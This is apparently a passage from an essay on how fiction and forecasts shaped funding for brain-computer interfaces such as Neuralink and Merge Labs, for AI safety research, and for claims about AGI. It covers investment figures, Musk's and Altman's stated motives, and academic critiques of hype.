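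The money is easiest to trace in the oldest of these cases, *Woman in the Moon* (1929). The director Fritz Lang and his studio, Ufa, commissioned the rocket scientist Hermann Oberth to build a two-metre rocket and launch it at the premiere. Until then Oberth had only theory, and he couldn't get money for a test rocket without already having one to show. The studio's publicity budget gave him that money. He never got the rocket ready to fly, but the film undoubtedly paid for research, and the motives are clear.

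Kirby chose his examples to show how filmmakers and scientists construct such prototypes. His examples can't show how often the method works, because he doesn't count the films with equally persuasive gadgets that nobody paid to build.

### Neuralink and the neural lace

Neuralink has an unusually direct link to a novel. At the 2016 Code Conference, Musk said that AI was advancing so fast that humans could expect to be left far behind, and he proposed a brain-computer interface as the remedy. Nautilus compares this interface to the "neural lace" in *Look to Windward*, one of the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are about a rich interstellar society, and Musk used the same name. He said he knew of no company working on one, then co-founded Neuralink.

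The timing is consistent with Banks having inspired the company, but Musk's stated reason was AI. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared humanity's possible future to that of monkeys and gorillas, which live in zoos and small patches of jungle because humans are cleverer and took the rest. Someone with that fear could have thought of brain implants without reading fiction. Researchers had been recording from electrodes in monkeys' brains for decades, and a paralysed man had used an implant to move a cursor in 2004. Banks may have given Musk a name and a picture of the finished product, which is roughly what the Budapest students took from *The Matrix*.

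Musk also borrowed selectively from Banks. In *Excession*, another Culture novel, a spaceship has a neural lace in its collection of torture instruments. Superintelligent machines run nearly everything in these books while the humans enjoy themselves, with or without a lace, so the device doesn't let anyone keep up with AI.

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos as declared readers of Banks. All four have also put money into brain-computer interfaces. Zuckerberg did so through Facebook's 2017 project, and Bezos through a 2022 investment in Synchron, which threads its implant through a blood vessel. This overlap is weak evidence of a link between the novels and the investments, because billionaires with an interest in computing are likely to invest in a wide range of technologies.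 Bill Gates, who is not one of the four, invested in the same Synchron round through his investment firm.

By late November 2026, Neuralink had raised $1.24 billion in the five financings that PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) records. More than half of that, $650 million, came in June 2025. The investors included the American venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink secures $650M series E funding to expand patient access*. Oman's sovereign wealth fund bought a stake of undisclosed size in 2026, which Zawya reports the fund described as part of a strategy of investing in future medical technologies and other innovative sectors. Estimates of the company's total value are less reliable. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Neuralink's prospects,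 warns that some valuations in this industry come from private share deals or from calculations based on them.

### Altman's Merge Labs

Merge Labs takes its name from the idea Altman wrote about in 2017. It came out of semi-secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others, as Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported. News reports cited by TechInformed put its value at about $850 million. Altman runs OpenAI and is one of Merge Labs' six co-founders, so OpenAI is an investor in a company he helped to start. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes his role at Merge Labs as "in a personal capacity".

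Merge Labs wants to read brain activity without putting wires into the brain. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of tissue, while the electrodes in current implants pick up only the cells near them. But ultrasound alone detects the activity of individual neurons poorly. The company hopes to get proteins into neurons so that they respond differently to ultrasound when active, which would let a device detect their activity from a distance. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

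Most of this can't yet be used on patients. The company won't say how it would deliver the proteins, though Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to make. Alex Blania, another co-founder, accepts that there is "still a lot of scientific risk" and expects the work to take many years.

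Altman's own wishes are more modest than the company's name suggests. At a press dinner he said that he would "definitely not sew something to my brain", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. He would like to think a question and have ChatGPT respond, and added that he might want the link to be "read-only". Such a link would be a much easier way to enter questions than typing, but it would fall well short of a merge because he and ChatGPT would not think as one.

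### Treating patients and selling the merge

Companies that make brain implants pitch them both as medical devices and as a way to merge with AI. Neuralink made both pitches in one sentence when it said the $650 million it had raised would help it "expand access to patients" and build devices that "deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence", as quoted in National Technology News' *Neuralink raises $650m in fresh capital*. Its results so far are medical. By early 2026 it had implanted its device in 21 people, and that July it released a video of a trial participant steering an electric wheelchair by thought.

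OpenAI's statement about Merge Labs, by contrast, never mentions patients or the conflict with AI that Altman feared in 2017. It says interfaces will give anyone a natural way to use AI. Merge Labs does plan to begin with medical trials, and Sumner Norman, one of its scientists, argues that restoring a lost ability and adding a new one lie on a continuum. That is partly true of the engineering, but a surgeon can more easily justify opening the skull of a paralysed person than that of a healthy one, and regulators will see the same difference.

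| Company | Recorded funding by late November 2026 | Most recent round | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $1.24 billion | $650 million, June 2025 | Control of devices for paralysed people; later, a closer link with AI |
| Science Corporation | $703 million | $400 million, November 2026 | An implant in the eye that restores some sight |
| Precision Neuroscience | $405 million | $250 million, September 2026 | A thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface, for patients |
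| Synchron | $325 million | $200 million, November 2025 | Control of devices for paralysed people |
| Merge Labs | $252 million | $252 million, January 2026 | Research on less invasive links between brains and AI |

PL Neuro's index, which is not presented as complete, counts $4.32 billion in funding across 31 companies. About 35% of it went to Neuralink and Merge Labs, whose founders talk openly about merging with AI. Most of the rest went to companies with a treatment to sell. For example, Dina (2026), in *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*, reports that Science Corporation raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion to bring its sight-restoring implant from Europe to the United States. So investors will put large sums into brain-computer interfaces without any promise of merging.

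Merge Labs is the better evidence that investors will pay for the promise of merging. Precision Neuroscience had been building electrodes for five years when investors valued it at just over $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience*). Merge Labs reached a valuation of $850 million with a few dozen employees and no device. Some of that surely reflects its scientists, who developed much of the underlying technology, and some reflects the involvement of Altman, who raises money easily. We can't tell from the valuation how much investors paid for the idea of merging itself.

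### Money for AI safety

Research on making AI safe also got its first large sum from Musk. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which that July divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. A year before those grants, Musk had mentioned *The Terminator* on television while explaining that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. But when the institute announced the grants, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that the Terminator scenario distracts from the real problems.

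Bostrom's philosophy book *Superintelligence* probably mattered more than the film. Musk had publicly recommended it in August 2014, five months before the donation. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, published long explanations of why it chose the cause, and these rely on arguments and forecasts rather than films.

Funding has grown a great deal since. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, had given more than $300 million by 2023 and offered another $40 million for technical research in one call in early 2025. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. In 2023, the British government put £100 million into what became its AI Security Institute. Adding these figures up gives a misleading total because some cover several years or other causes, and because AI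 companies, which may well spend more on safety than all the charities together, seldom publish the amount.

Critics say that this attention to extinction takes money from work on the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this claim on individual readers, but their test doesn't show how a foundation divides a fixed budget. Grants to two groups that study present harms give the claim little support. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after hundreds of experts and executives signed the statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American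 foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

These grants show little more than that funding did not suddenly collapse. Foundations take months to decide, so Ford may have settled the August grants before the extinction statement appeared. Interest in every kind of AI risk rose after ChatGPT's release, and the two groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Officials' time may also be scarcer than money. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. President Biden's executive order of the previous month, however, included provisions on bias, fraud, privacy and jobs.

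### Forecasts as fictions that raise money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues, more radically, that the forecasts themselves are the stories to worry about. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can, a "sociotechnical fiction". He means that people don't recognise it as imagined because it comes from laboratories and companies instead of novelists. Ordinary hype rests on promises of quick results and collapses when they fail to arrive. What he calls deep hype rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can check it and the money keeps coming.

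His argument explains why vague promises can be better for fundraising than exact ones. A company that says it will make insulin and doesn't has failed, whereas one with a broad enough mission can change its product and carry on. Among brain implant companies, Science Corporation can be judged by whether its patients see better. Merge Labs has a mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", and it is hard to think of a result that would show in 2030 that it had failed.

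Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make a related argument about government. They compare three manifestos: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's on extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's in praise of unrestrained technology, and DAIR's on justice for marginalised communities. They argue that each manifesto makes some policies look natural and others unthinkable. Andreessen's associates critics of technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator, which lets him avoid answering them, much like the alibi Kitzinger described.

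Both papers analyse what people wrote and said. Neither links a text to a person who approved funding, and no study appears to have traced a government research budget, or an investment in brain implants, to a story about merging. Kirby's interviews come closest, but they concern films on other subjects. To show such a link, a researcher would need investors' memos or committee papers from before the decision, and some reason to think the decision would have been different without the story. Venture capital firms rarely release such memos. Government archives are more promising, as the records on *WarGames* show, although those records establish only that a president asked a question.

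The main reply to the hype critique is that forecasts of fast progress in AI have often turned out too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They put the chance at 2.3%, and two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

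That weakens the claim that nobody can check such forecasts. AGI is also hard to dismiss as having no technical basis now that AI systems solve famous open problems. A weaker version of the critique still holds. A forecast can be accurate and still serve as a sales pitch, and the money it attracts buys the computers that help it come true. Transforming civilisation also requires much more than doing well at mathematics, so a company can beat every benchmark without delivering what it promised investors.

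Forecasts about merging have a much worse record than forecasts about AI. In 2017, Musk thought that people without disabilities might be using a brain interface in eight to ten years. In 2019, he hoped to have an implant in a patient by the end of 2020, but Neuralink did not implant one until January 2024. In the summer of 2026, the company was still testing its device in clinical trials.
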